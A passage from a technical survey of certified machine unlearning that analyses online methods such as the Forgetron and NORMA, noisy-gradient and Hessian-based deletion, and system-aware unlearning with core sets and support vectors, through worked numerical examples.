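provided that the deleted examples did not arrive too early. Here D is the diameter of the set of allowed models, L is the steepest slope of any loss, and κ measures how quickly the total loss rises away from its minimum. The i-th request arrives in round τᵢ and concerns the example from round uᵢ.

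The first term has the usual √T growth of online gradient descent, and the last comes from the noise. Older examples are now harder to delete, because early steps were larger and nothing has reduced their effect. For one deletion in round 10,000, the square root is 0.1 if the example arrived in round 1,000 and 10 if it arrived in round 10. A constant step size gives a bound that doesn't depend on when the examples arrived, but the operator must know T and k in advance.

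For strongly convex losses, the 2025 preprint gives a regret bound of

(L²/μ) (log T + 2k² + (√3 dk^1.7/ε) √(Σ τᵢ² γ^(4(τᵢ − uᵢ))/uᵢ⁴)).

The last term falls exponentially with the time between learning and deletion. However, the preprint combines a step size of 1/(μt) with the γ for the constant step size 2/(β + μ), and shrinking steps bring two models together more slowly.

The running average from earlier shows the problem. Its loss has β = μ = 1, so the formula gives γ = 0, and the operator would add no noise one round after the deleted example. For the values 0, 9 and 6, the estimate is 5, whereas training with the 9's round left empty gives 2. The gap between the two estimates was 4.5 right after the 9, and the next step reduced it only to 3.

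The method still works with a different fading factor. Once t is at least β/μ, the step in round t multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/t. The gap in round τ is then at most L/(μτ). In the example this bound is 9/3 = 3, which equals the true gap. With noise scaled to this bound, regret still grows logarithmically for a fixed number of deletions, but the influence fades in proportion to 1/τ rather than exponentially.

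Hu and colleagues compare passive unlearning with discarding the model and starting again after each deletion. Restarting removes the example's influence completely, but it multiplies the main term of the regret by about k.

### Testing the Forgetron

The Forgetron meets the condition on its state if the state includes the order of the stored examples and, in the self-tuned version, the counters. A measure of distance between two runs would have to include these too.

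The Forgetron also meets the condition on update size. In the basic version with a budget of 1,000, inserting an example moves the model by at most 1, shrinking moves it by less than 0.2, and eviction moves it by at most 0.032. One round therefore moves the model by less than 1.23. The self-tuned version also has a limit, but it is far higher. On the stream of unrelated instances, its update on mistake 1,883 shrinks a thousand weights at once and moves the model by about 18.6.

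The Forgetron fails the condition on contraction. Suppose two models differ only in the direction of one example, with label +1, which they score at 0.01 and −0.01. With K(x, x) = 1, the models are 0.02 apart. The first model classifies the example correctly, so it doesn't change. The second misclassifies it and, under the update Dekel and colleagues define, adds the example at full weight, which raises its score to 0.99 before the shrinking step. At that point the models are 0.98 apart, 49 times the original distance.

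Shrinking hardly helps, since the constant factor for a budget of 1,000 reduces the new distance only to about 0.977. If the scores had been 0.001 and −0.001, the distance would have grown about 500-fold, so no fixed γ can cover every case.

Shrinking does help in rounds where both models err and shrink by the same factor, because it multiplies the difference between them by that factor before any eviction. Problems arise in rounds where only one model errs, and the turning arrows produce such a round every time.

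### NORMA and a version that would qualify

An algorithm related to the Forgetron comes closer. Kivinen, Smola and Williamson published NORMA, an online kernel method, in 2004. It performs gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty of ½λ‖f‖², which gives the update

f ← (1 − ηλ)f − ηℓ′K(x, ·),

where η is the step size and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at the current score. Every stored weight shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ in every round, including rounds with a correct prediction.

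With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, weights fall by 5 per cent per round. If the slope is never steeper than 1, a term has a weight of at most 0.00002 after 200 rounds, so NORMA can drop it with almost no effect. All the terms older than that together could change the model by at most 0.00035. NORMA can therefore delete the raw record after a fixed number of rounds, whereas the Forgetron deletes it only after enough further mistakes.

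NORMA meets the conditions on state and update size. With these settings, the model's norm never exceeds 1/λ = 10, and each round moves the model by at most 2η = 1, apart from the tiny effect of dropping old terms. Whether the update is a contraction depends on the loss. For classification, NORMA commonly uses a hinge loss, whose slope jumps from −1 to 0 where the margin reaches a target.

A stream that repeats one example with label +1 shows the effect of this jump. Let K(x, x) and the target margin both be 1. Each round, the learner reduces the score by 5 per cent, then adds 0.5 if the score was below 1 before the reduction. The score after each of the first five rounds is 0.5, 0.975, 1.43, 1.35 and 1.29. It falls below 1 in round 10, jumps to 1.45 in round 11, and then jumps again every eight or nine rounds.

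Deleting the first example delays this pattern by one round. Each time the full run jumps, the run without that example is still just below 1, so a gap of about 0.45 keeps returning, and regular shrinking has not made the example's influence fade.

The gap does have a ceiling. When only one of the two models receives the extra term, that term moves its score towards the other's, which gives

(new gap)² ≤ (1 − ηλ)² (old gap)² + η².

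The gap therefore never exceeds 1.6 for η = 0.5, or about 0.22 for η = 0.01. An operator could add enough noise to hide a gap of this size, but would gain nothing by waiting, because the bound is the same for old and new examples.

Replacing the hinge loss with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), removes the jump. The learner then adds each example with a weight of η/(1 + e^(y f(x))), which changes gradually with the score. If two models score an example at 0.01 and −0.01, they add it with weights of 0.249 and 0.251 respectively, and the gap between their scores falls from 0.02 to 0.0165. In general, each round multiplies the gap by at most 0.95. On the repeated example, both runs settle at a score of 1.63.

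Noise does not hide a raw image in the store, so if z is still there, the operator must delete it and its term. Removing the term changes the model by at most about η(1 − ηλ)^ℓ, and the noise must account for this change.

The noise also needs a finite number of coordinates. A Gaussian kernel's feature space has infinitely many, and equal noise in all of them would be infinitely large. One remedy is to approximate the kernel with d fixed features. The noise then has an expected squared size of dσ², which grows with d.

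The logistic version of NORMA offers another remedy. It stores every example, whether the prediction was right or wrong, so once z is gone, both runs hold the same examples and differ only in their weights. Adding noise to the weights, of which there are at most 200, could hide the difference if the noise's scale covers the largest possible change in them. Noise on the weights cannot hide the difference in the Forgetron when the two runs store different examples, which can happen.

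These changes turn the Forgetron into a different algorithm. It would update after correct predictions, store more people's examples for a shorter time, and lose useful information at the same rate as personal information. If an example loses 5 per cent of its weight each round, its weight halves in about 14 rounds. At 0.1 per cent, halving takes about 693 rounds, which keeps useful information longer, but the deleted example's influence may also last correspondingly longer.

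### Methods that do more than wait

The active version by Hu and colleagues moves the model towards the retrained one before adding noise. It first takes gradient steps on all past examples, then on all except the deleted ones. The noise can then be smaller, and the regret bound no longer depends on when the deleted examples arrived. However, the operator must store every past example, and the regret bound requires the best model for each example to be close to the best model overall.

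Hu and colleagues count about log τ steps for an active deletion in round τ, against τ steps for retraining. These step counts are misleading about total work, because each active step uses the gradients of all the examples. With 60,000 examples, γ = 0.8 and μD = L, the initial stage takes 50 steps and three million gradient calculations, while a full replay takes 60,000 gradient calculations. The active method therefore needs more computation overall, although it can calculate the gradients within a step in parallel.

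In *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) use contraction on a fixed dataset instead of a stream. They add noise at every training step. After a deletion request, they replace the deleted example with another and continue the same noisy training, so the operator must keep the remaining data. For smooth, strongly convex losses and a small enough step size η, each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − ηm, where m is the strong-convexity constant that Hu and colleagues call μ.

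Retraining may start far from the model it ends at, while this method starts from a model that differs by the effect of one example. Smaller batches give more steps per pass through the data, so the example's influence fades more. With 10,000 examples and ηm = 0.01, a pass with batches of 100 takes 100 steps and reduces the gap by 63 per cent, while a pass with batches of 1,000 takes ten steps and reduces it by 10 per cent. The bound on the gap starts about 1.5 times as large with the smaller batches, because each example has more weight in its batch, but it is smaller by the end of the pass.

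In experiments, Chien and colleagues matched the accuracy of earlier gradient-based methods at the same privacy level. They used 2 per cent as many gradient calculations with small batches, and 10 per cent as many with the full dataset at each step.

Over a long series of deletion requests, methods that fine-tune on the remaining data either lose accuracy or need more computation per deletion. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, avoid this by comparing the released model with a different reference model, one that went through the same series of deletions but was never trained on the group now being deleted. For smooth, strongly convex losses and requests that are independent of one another, a fixed amount of fine-tuning per deletion then keeps the drop in performance bounded, however many requests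 arrive.

In tests with logistic regression on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, their algorithm needed fewer corrective steps than existing methods to handle successive deletions. Unlike the usual guarantee, though, theirs compares the result with a model that is itself produced by approximate deletions, so it doesn't establish a match with a model trained from scratch on the remaining data.

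### Storing a correction for every example

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, calculate in advance how the model should change if any one example has to go. For an example u that training used once, the stored correction is

a₋ᵤ = (I − ηHₜ) ⋯ (I − ηHᵤ₊₁) · (η/b) ∇ℓ(wᵤ; u).

The last part is the step that u caused, with its sign reversed, and b is the batch size. Each factor before it adjusts it for one later step, using that step's Hessian H. If training used the example several times, the correction is the sum of these products. The method needs only the Hessian's product with a vector, not the full Hessian, and computing that product takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

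For the earlier estimate from the values 2, 4 and 6, the stored correction for the 4 is −0.75, which gives the exact result. When the loss's curvature varies, the correction is only approximate, and the operator adds noise to mask the error.

After a request, the operator adds one stored vector to the model, then adds the noise. On MNIST, Qiao and colleagues deleted a fifth of the training examples from a small neural network, one at a time. The deletions took 0.027 seconds in total, about 26,000 times faster than retraining after each request. But most of the computation happened before the requests. Preparing the vectors took 534 seconds, compared with about 690 seconds for all the retraining, a total implied by the reported speed-up.

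The method stores a vector for each training example, with one number per model parameter, so storage grows with the number of examples times the number of parameters. The network has 21,840 parameters, and its vectors took up 0.08 gigabytes, enough for about a thousand images at four bytes per number. All 60,000 MNIST images would need about 5.2 gigabytes. A language model would need far more because it has many more parameters.

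Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors can themselves create privacy risks, and suggest that each user keep their own vector, like the tickets of Ghazi and colleagues. Even then, the other users' vectors depend on the deleted example, because the operator calculated them along a training run that included it. Removing only the deleted example's vector therefore doesn't make the whole stored state match what retraining would produce.

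The guarantee for the neural network was also very weak. It used ε = 100 and δ = 0.1, compared with ε = 1 and δ = 0.001 for logistic regression. An ε of 100 allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of about 10⁴³, which rules out practically nothing. The correction was still useful, since accuracy was only 2.25 percentage points lower than with retraining.

*LMCleaner* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that are still being trained. It tracks the unwanted influence through a short window of recent training steps, which contains most of it, and adds noise to mask the rest. In its experiments, deletion was more than 100 times as fast as with competing methods. The guarantee depends on a reliable limit on the influence outside the window. For a contraction, γ gives this limit, but a neural network's loss can curve downwards in some directions, and a gradient step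 then moves two models further apart in those directions.

### Do neural networks lose early examples?

Researchers can still measure fading where no general limit is available. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found that privacy attacks become less successful on examples that standard image, speech and language models haven't seen recently. They suggest that when a model trains on a very large dataset, examples seen early may gain some privacy while those seen later lose some. They also show that, in the worst case, a model with a non-convex loss can memorize an example forever.

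The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a formal definition for such measurements. A training algorithm (A, α, k)-forgets an example if the privacy attack A has a success rate of at most α on that example k steps after the algorithm last used it. Because k is counted from the last use, repeated passes through the data limit how much an example's influence can fade. If training makes five passes, every example's last use falls in the final fifth of the run.

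The speed of forgetting also varies between examples. According to *Memorization in deep learning*, Toneva and colleagues (2019) found that networks are prone to forget atypical and noisy examples during training. Maini and colleagues (2022) trained networks until they classified one set of data perfectly, then continued training on another set. The networks soon forgot the noisy examples but kept the atypical ones for longer. An average rate of forgetting may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a model forgets an unusual record.

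The definition covers one attack at a time, and another attack may succeed where the first fails. For example, a search of the active set would miss the evicted arrow at 0°, but an attacker could calculate that arrow's direction from its successor's weight.

More trials of the same attack don't close this gap. If an attack fails on all 1,000 randomly chosen examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would succeed on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar examples. This limit doesn't apply to a stronger attack or to an example unlike those in the sample.

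An attack on the final model can also fail while the example still affects the model's behaviour. An early text like those Wang and colleagues found influential can shape what a model learns from later texts without leaving anything an attacker could extract. The recency effect that Yu and colleagues found is likewise evidence that later training weakens earlier learning, but it does not put an upper bound on the influence that remains.

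An approximate unlearning guarantee limits how well any attack, known or unknown, can work on the models it applies to. With ε = 0.69 and δ = 1/100,000, a test that wrongly detects a deleted example's influence in 1 per cent of runs that never used the example can correctly detect it in at most about 2 per cent of runs that did. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who also has the model from before the deletion. Qiao and colleagues tried such an attack, and it also worked well against full retraining.

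## Does keeping fewer examples make deletion easier?

Keeping fewer examples can make deletion harder when the goal is to match a model retrained without the deleted example. This is because deletion may need information that ordinary training discards, as Radić and colleagues conclude.

Lu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they define unlearning differently. Their standard, system-aware unlearning, protects a deleted example against an observer who can see everything the system still stores but none of the data it has discarded. Under this definition, a system that stores less exposes less, and most deletions need no work.

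### A guarantee against an observer of the system

Suppose an operator picks 100 of 10,000 examples at random, trains a model on them and discards the rest. If somebody asks to delete one of the 100, the operator retrains on the other 99. This does not match retraining from scratch, which would pick 100 examples from the remaining 9,999, but Lu and colleagues still count it as a valid deletion. The observer finds a model and 99 examples, which reveal nothing about the deleted one, and cannot compare the model with one retrained from scratch because the other 9,900 examples are gone.

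For the formal definition, let S be the training data, U the examples to delete, and I(S, U) everything the system stores after learning from S and deleting U, including the model. An algorithm meets the standard if every S has a subset S′ such that, for every U and every set F of possible states,

P(I(S, U) ∈ F) ≤ e^ε P(I(S′∖U, ∅) ∈ F) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. S′∖U is S′ without the deleted examples, and ∅ is an empty list of requests. When ε and δ are both zero, the system ends up as if it had trained on S′∖U and had never received anything else. In the example, S′ is the 100 examples the learner picked.

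The definition is strict in that it covers the whole stored state, not just the published model. If S′ is all of S, the definition becomes the "perfect" unlearning of Neel and colleagues. It is looser than retraining because S′ can be much smaller than S, although S′ must not depend on which examples people later ask to delete. The guarantee assumes that people choose their requests without knowing the algorithm's random choices.

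The argument for a small memory is that deleting an example outside S′ leaves S′∖U unchanged, so the operator has nothing to do. A thief who copied the entire system would find neither the example nor anything computed from it.

### Core sets

A core set C(S) is a part of the training data that gives the same model as the full data when the algorithm trains on it alone. To use it as S′, Lu and colleagues require a further condition:

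C(C(S)∖U) = C(S)∖U.

In other words, if the operator removes any examples from the core set and reruns the selection on the rest, the selection must keep every remaining example. The operator can then store only the core set and apply any exact deletion method to it. Without this condition, removing U could leave the system with examples that the selection would have discarded if run on S′∖U.

### Storing a point only when its direction is new

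Lu and colleagues satisfy the condition with an existing selection method, the BBQ sampler. It processes T points one at a time, each a vector x of d numbers with length at most 1, and keeps a matrix A that summarizes the points stored so far. A starts as k times the identity matrix, where k is the number of stored points the operator expects to delete. The sampler stores x only if

xᵀA⁻¹x > T^(−κ),

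where κ is a setting between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is large if the store contains few points in the direction of x. After storing x with its label y, the sampler adds xxᵀ to A and yx to a second sum, b. The final classifier is the sign of wᵀx, with w = A⁻¹b, which is a least-squares fit to the stored points.

Suppose T is 10,000, κ is 0.5, k is 10, and each point is one of ten perpendicular unit vectors. The threshold is then 0.01. Once the store contains n copies of a vector, the left-hand side for the next copy is 1/(10 + n), so the sampler stores only the first 90 copies of each vector, or 900 of the 10,000 points.

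To delete a stored point z, the operator subtracts its terms from A and b, as in the earlier least-squares examples, and removes it from the store. Updating w takes on the order of d² operations. The other stored points would still pass the test, because

xᵀ(A − zzᵀ)⁻¹x = xᵀA⁻¹x + (xᵀA⁻¹z)²/(1 − zᵀA⁻¹z),

and the last term is never negative. Removing a point can only make the others look newer. This proves the core-set condition, provided that the threshold stays fixed. If a rerun on the remaining 899 points calculated a new threshold from that number, the threshold would rise to about 0.033, and the sampler would keep only 20 copies of each vector. The operator therefore has to treat the threshold as a constant chosen in advance.

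The result differs from that of retraining. After one deletion, the store contains 89 copies of one vector, but retraining would also have stored the 91st copy. Feedback affects which points are stored, but not each point's terms in A and b. Lu and colleagues compare the result with a run on S′∖U, so they don't have to undo the choice of which points to store.

### Memory, accuracy and speed

The sampler stores at most on the order of d T^κ log T points. For a million points in ten dimensions with κ = 0.5, this is about 138,000, ignoring a constant factor. The number grows more slowly than T, so the method avoids the storage lower bound for exact unlearning of linear classifiers, which applies to the retraining standard.

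There is also a limit on deletions, but it concerns accuracy. Removal stays exact in the system-aware sense however many points people delete. For data with a margin of γ, Lu and colleagues guarantee that the classifier's expected error stays close to the best possible for up to

k = O(γ² T^κ / (d log T · log(1/δ)))

deletions of stored points, where δ is now the probability that the guarantee fails. A higher κ allows more deletions but also stores more points and weakens the accuracy bound. The guarantee is very weak at realistic sizes. With the constants in the proof, ten dimensions, a margin of 0.1, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, it covers a single stored deletion only if there are about 170 trillion training points.

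Only deletions of stored points count towards the limit. If the store holds 1 per cent of the data and the limit is ten stored deletions, the operator can accept 100 random requests with at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding it. The sampler is more likely to store points in uncommon directions, so the operator reaches the limit sooner if people with unusual records are more likely to ask for deletion.

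Lu and colleagues tested the method on 249,215 shopping records with 600 features and on 200,000 synthetic points with 100 features and a margin of 0.1. They deleted 80,000 points from each, all with the label −1:

| Dataset and method | Training (seconds) | All deletions (seconds) | Share of data stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, selective sampling | 186.3 | 58.3 | 13.1% |
| Shopping, SISA | 30.2 | 1,174.3 | 100% |
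| Shopping, exact retraining | 1,828.7 | 579.3 | 100% |
| Synthetic, selective sampling | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Synthetic, SISA | 20.6 | 697.1 | 100% |
| Synthetic, exact retraining | 67.8 | 27.1 | 100% |

On the shopping records, selective sampling was about as accurate as exact retraining. SISA started out the most accurate but lost more accuracy as the deletions made one label rarer. On the synthetic data, all three methods started out equally accurate, and selective sampling again held up better than SISA. Accuracy therefore held up through far more deletions than the theory guarantees.

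The memory comparison is less convincing. As with the earlier least-squares learners, the sums A and b over all the data are enough for exact removal by the retraining standard if each request includes the record to delete. For the shopping records, these sums contain about 361,000 numbers. Selective sampling keeps the same two sums plus about 32,600 raw records, which contain nearly 20 million numbers. Selective sampling saves computation and needs fewer labels, but for this kind of model an operator can achieve stricter deletion with less memory by storing no examples.

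### The Forgetron's active set

The Forgetron also stores a small part of its data, but this active set may not be a core set. Dekel and colleagues' rule for storing an example depends on its label and on the current model. Lu and colleagues warn that selection rules that depend on labels can fail the core-set condition, because a point that qualified before a deletion may not qualify afterwards.

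Three training examples are enough to show this for the self-tuned version with a budget of at least 3. They are vectors pointing at 0°, 120° and 180°, all with label +1. The algorithm doesn't need to evict any of them, so it never shrinks their weights, and every stored weight is 1.

| New arrow | Score in the full run | Stored? | Score without the 0° arrow | Stored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | yes | – | – |
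| 120° | −0.5 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 180° | −0.5 | yes | 0.5 | no |

Here C(S) consists of all three arrows. Deleting the one at 0° leaves those at 120° and 180°, but a rerun on these two stores only the one at 120°. The arrow at 180° was misclassified in the original run only because the 0° arrow had lowered its score. In the BBQ sampler, deleting a point can only strengthen the reason for storing the others, but in the Forgetron it can also remove that reason.

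The operator could instead rerun the Forgetron on the remaining stored arrows and accept the result. This meets the system-aware definition for one set of requests, but not for a series. After the first deletion, the rerun discards the arrow at 180°. If the owner of the 120° arrow then asks for deletion, removing it leaves the store empty, whereas a run on S′ without either deleted arrow would have stored the one at 180°.

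Eviction causes a more basic problem. With a budget of 2, the same stream evicts the 0° arrow on the third mistake and leaves those at 120° and 180°, each with a weight of about 0.48. Training on these two alone would store only the one at 120°, with a weight of 1. The active set therefore isn't a core set, because it fails to reproduce the model even before anybody requests a deletion. The evicted arrow also affected the counters M and Q. A log of every mistake, including evicted ones, would reproduce the state, but it would grow without limit and, as the three arrows show, would still fail the condition for deletions.

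### Giving up equality with retraining

The obvious objection to system-aware unlearning is that it drops the comparison with retraining, which *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) still describes as the established formal definition of unlearning. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm fails this comparison.

They reply that privacy doesn't require adding the points that retraining would have stored, because an attacker could never have known that an unstored point existed and should have been stored. They also offer a theorem based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The theorem states that S′∖U reveals no more about the deleted examples U than S∖U does. They reason that S′ is a subset of S fixed before any request arrives, so an attacker who sees only part of the remaining data cannot learn more than one who sees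 all of it.

The theorem does not hold in general. Suppose each of the stream's 10,000 points is drawn independently and uniformly from the ten perpendicular vectors, and the owner of the first point asks for its deletion. The remaining 9,999 points contain no information about the first one, because it was drawn independently. But the store now contains 89 copies of one vector and, almost certainly, 90 of each of the others, so anyone who sees it can tell which vector the operator deleted. Retraining would have replaced the missing copy and hidden which vector was deleted.

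The proof's error is assuming that someone who knows S∖U can tell which of its points belong to S′. Which points belong to S′ depends on the deleted point, because it took a place in the store that a later copy would otherwise have filled. The algorithm still meets the system-aware definition exactly, with ε = δ = 0, so the definition permits this leak.

Unstored data still cannot leak from the BBQ sampler, because an unstored point changes neither A nor b. But a stored point can indirectly influence the rest of the store, and that influence can survive the point's deletion, as it can survive eviction from the Forgetron. A system-aware guarantee may still be useful if the operator is mainly concerned about theft of raw records, but it does not ensure that the store reveals nothing about a deleted record.

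### Deleting support vectors

A support vector machine's classifier depends only on certain training examples, called support vectors, so most deletions don't change it. Egger, Bitar and Urbanke (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning by Model Splitting and Core Sample Selection*, prove that if an operator deletes only examples that are not support vectors, retraining a linear machine gives the same model. These deletions meet the retraining standard with no work, like deletions of examples that a Forgetron classified correctly.

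*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) calls a selection method a stable compression scheme if removing an unselected example leaves the selection unchanged. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (2024) gives the support vector machine as a notable stable compression scheme, with at most d + 1 selected points in d dimensions. The Forgetron's active set is stable in this sense until the first eviction. After that, an example missing from the active set can still have affected which examples are in it.

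A support vector machine can also keep its selection small in spaces with very many dimensions. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) shows that r²/γ² examples are enough to rebuild the classifier for separable data, where r is the radius of the data and γ the margin. With a radius of 1 and a margin of 0.1, that is 100 examples, however large the dataset. The Perceptron's mistake bound gives the same limit on its active set for such data. The support vector machine's advantages are that its result doesn't depend on the order of the data and that it has no evicted examples whose effects could remain.

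Stability covers only the examples outside the selection, whereas the core-set condition also covers those inside it. Lu and colleagues suggest using the support vectors of a hard-margin machine as S′, but these can fail the condition. Consider three points with label +1:

a = (−2, 1, −2), b = (1, 0, 0), c = (2, 0, 1).

The shortest vector that gives all three points a margin of at least 1 is w = (1, 1, −1). Each margin is exactly 1, and all three points are support vectors. Deleting a changes the shortest vector to w = (1, 0, 0). The margin of c is now 2, so c is no longer a support vector. If the system discards c and somebody later deletes b, no stored examples remain, although training on c alone would have kept c. As with the three arrows, retraining on the stored examples works for one set of deletion requests but not for a series.

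When a deleted example is a support vector, Egger and colleagues suggest retraining either on all the remaining data or, to save time, on only the remaining support vectors. The second option generally gives a different model from full retraining and may reduce accuracy. It still counts as exact deletion under their "generalized" definition, which requires the model to match one trained on some subset of the data that excludes the deleted examples. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they let the operator choose this subset after the deletion request arrives.

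They extend the idea to neural networks by replacing the last layer with a linear support vector machine. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of features, which the support vector machine classifies. On Fashion MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, they trained the network 100 times and ranked the images by how often each became a support vector. They plan to train the earlier layers on only the highest-ranked images, called the core samples, and the support vector machine on all the images. Deleting an image outside the core would then require retraining the last layer at most.

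With 20,000 core images, average accuracy was 88.8 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent when the earlier layers trained on everything. The operator could delete any of the other 40,000 images without retraining those layers. With 10,000 core images, accuracy fell to 82.9 per cent. The ranking used to select the core came from training runs on the full dataset, so an image outside the core may have affected the selection, and deleting that image does not change it.
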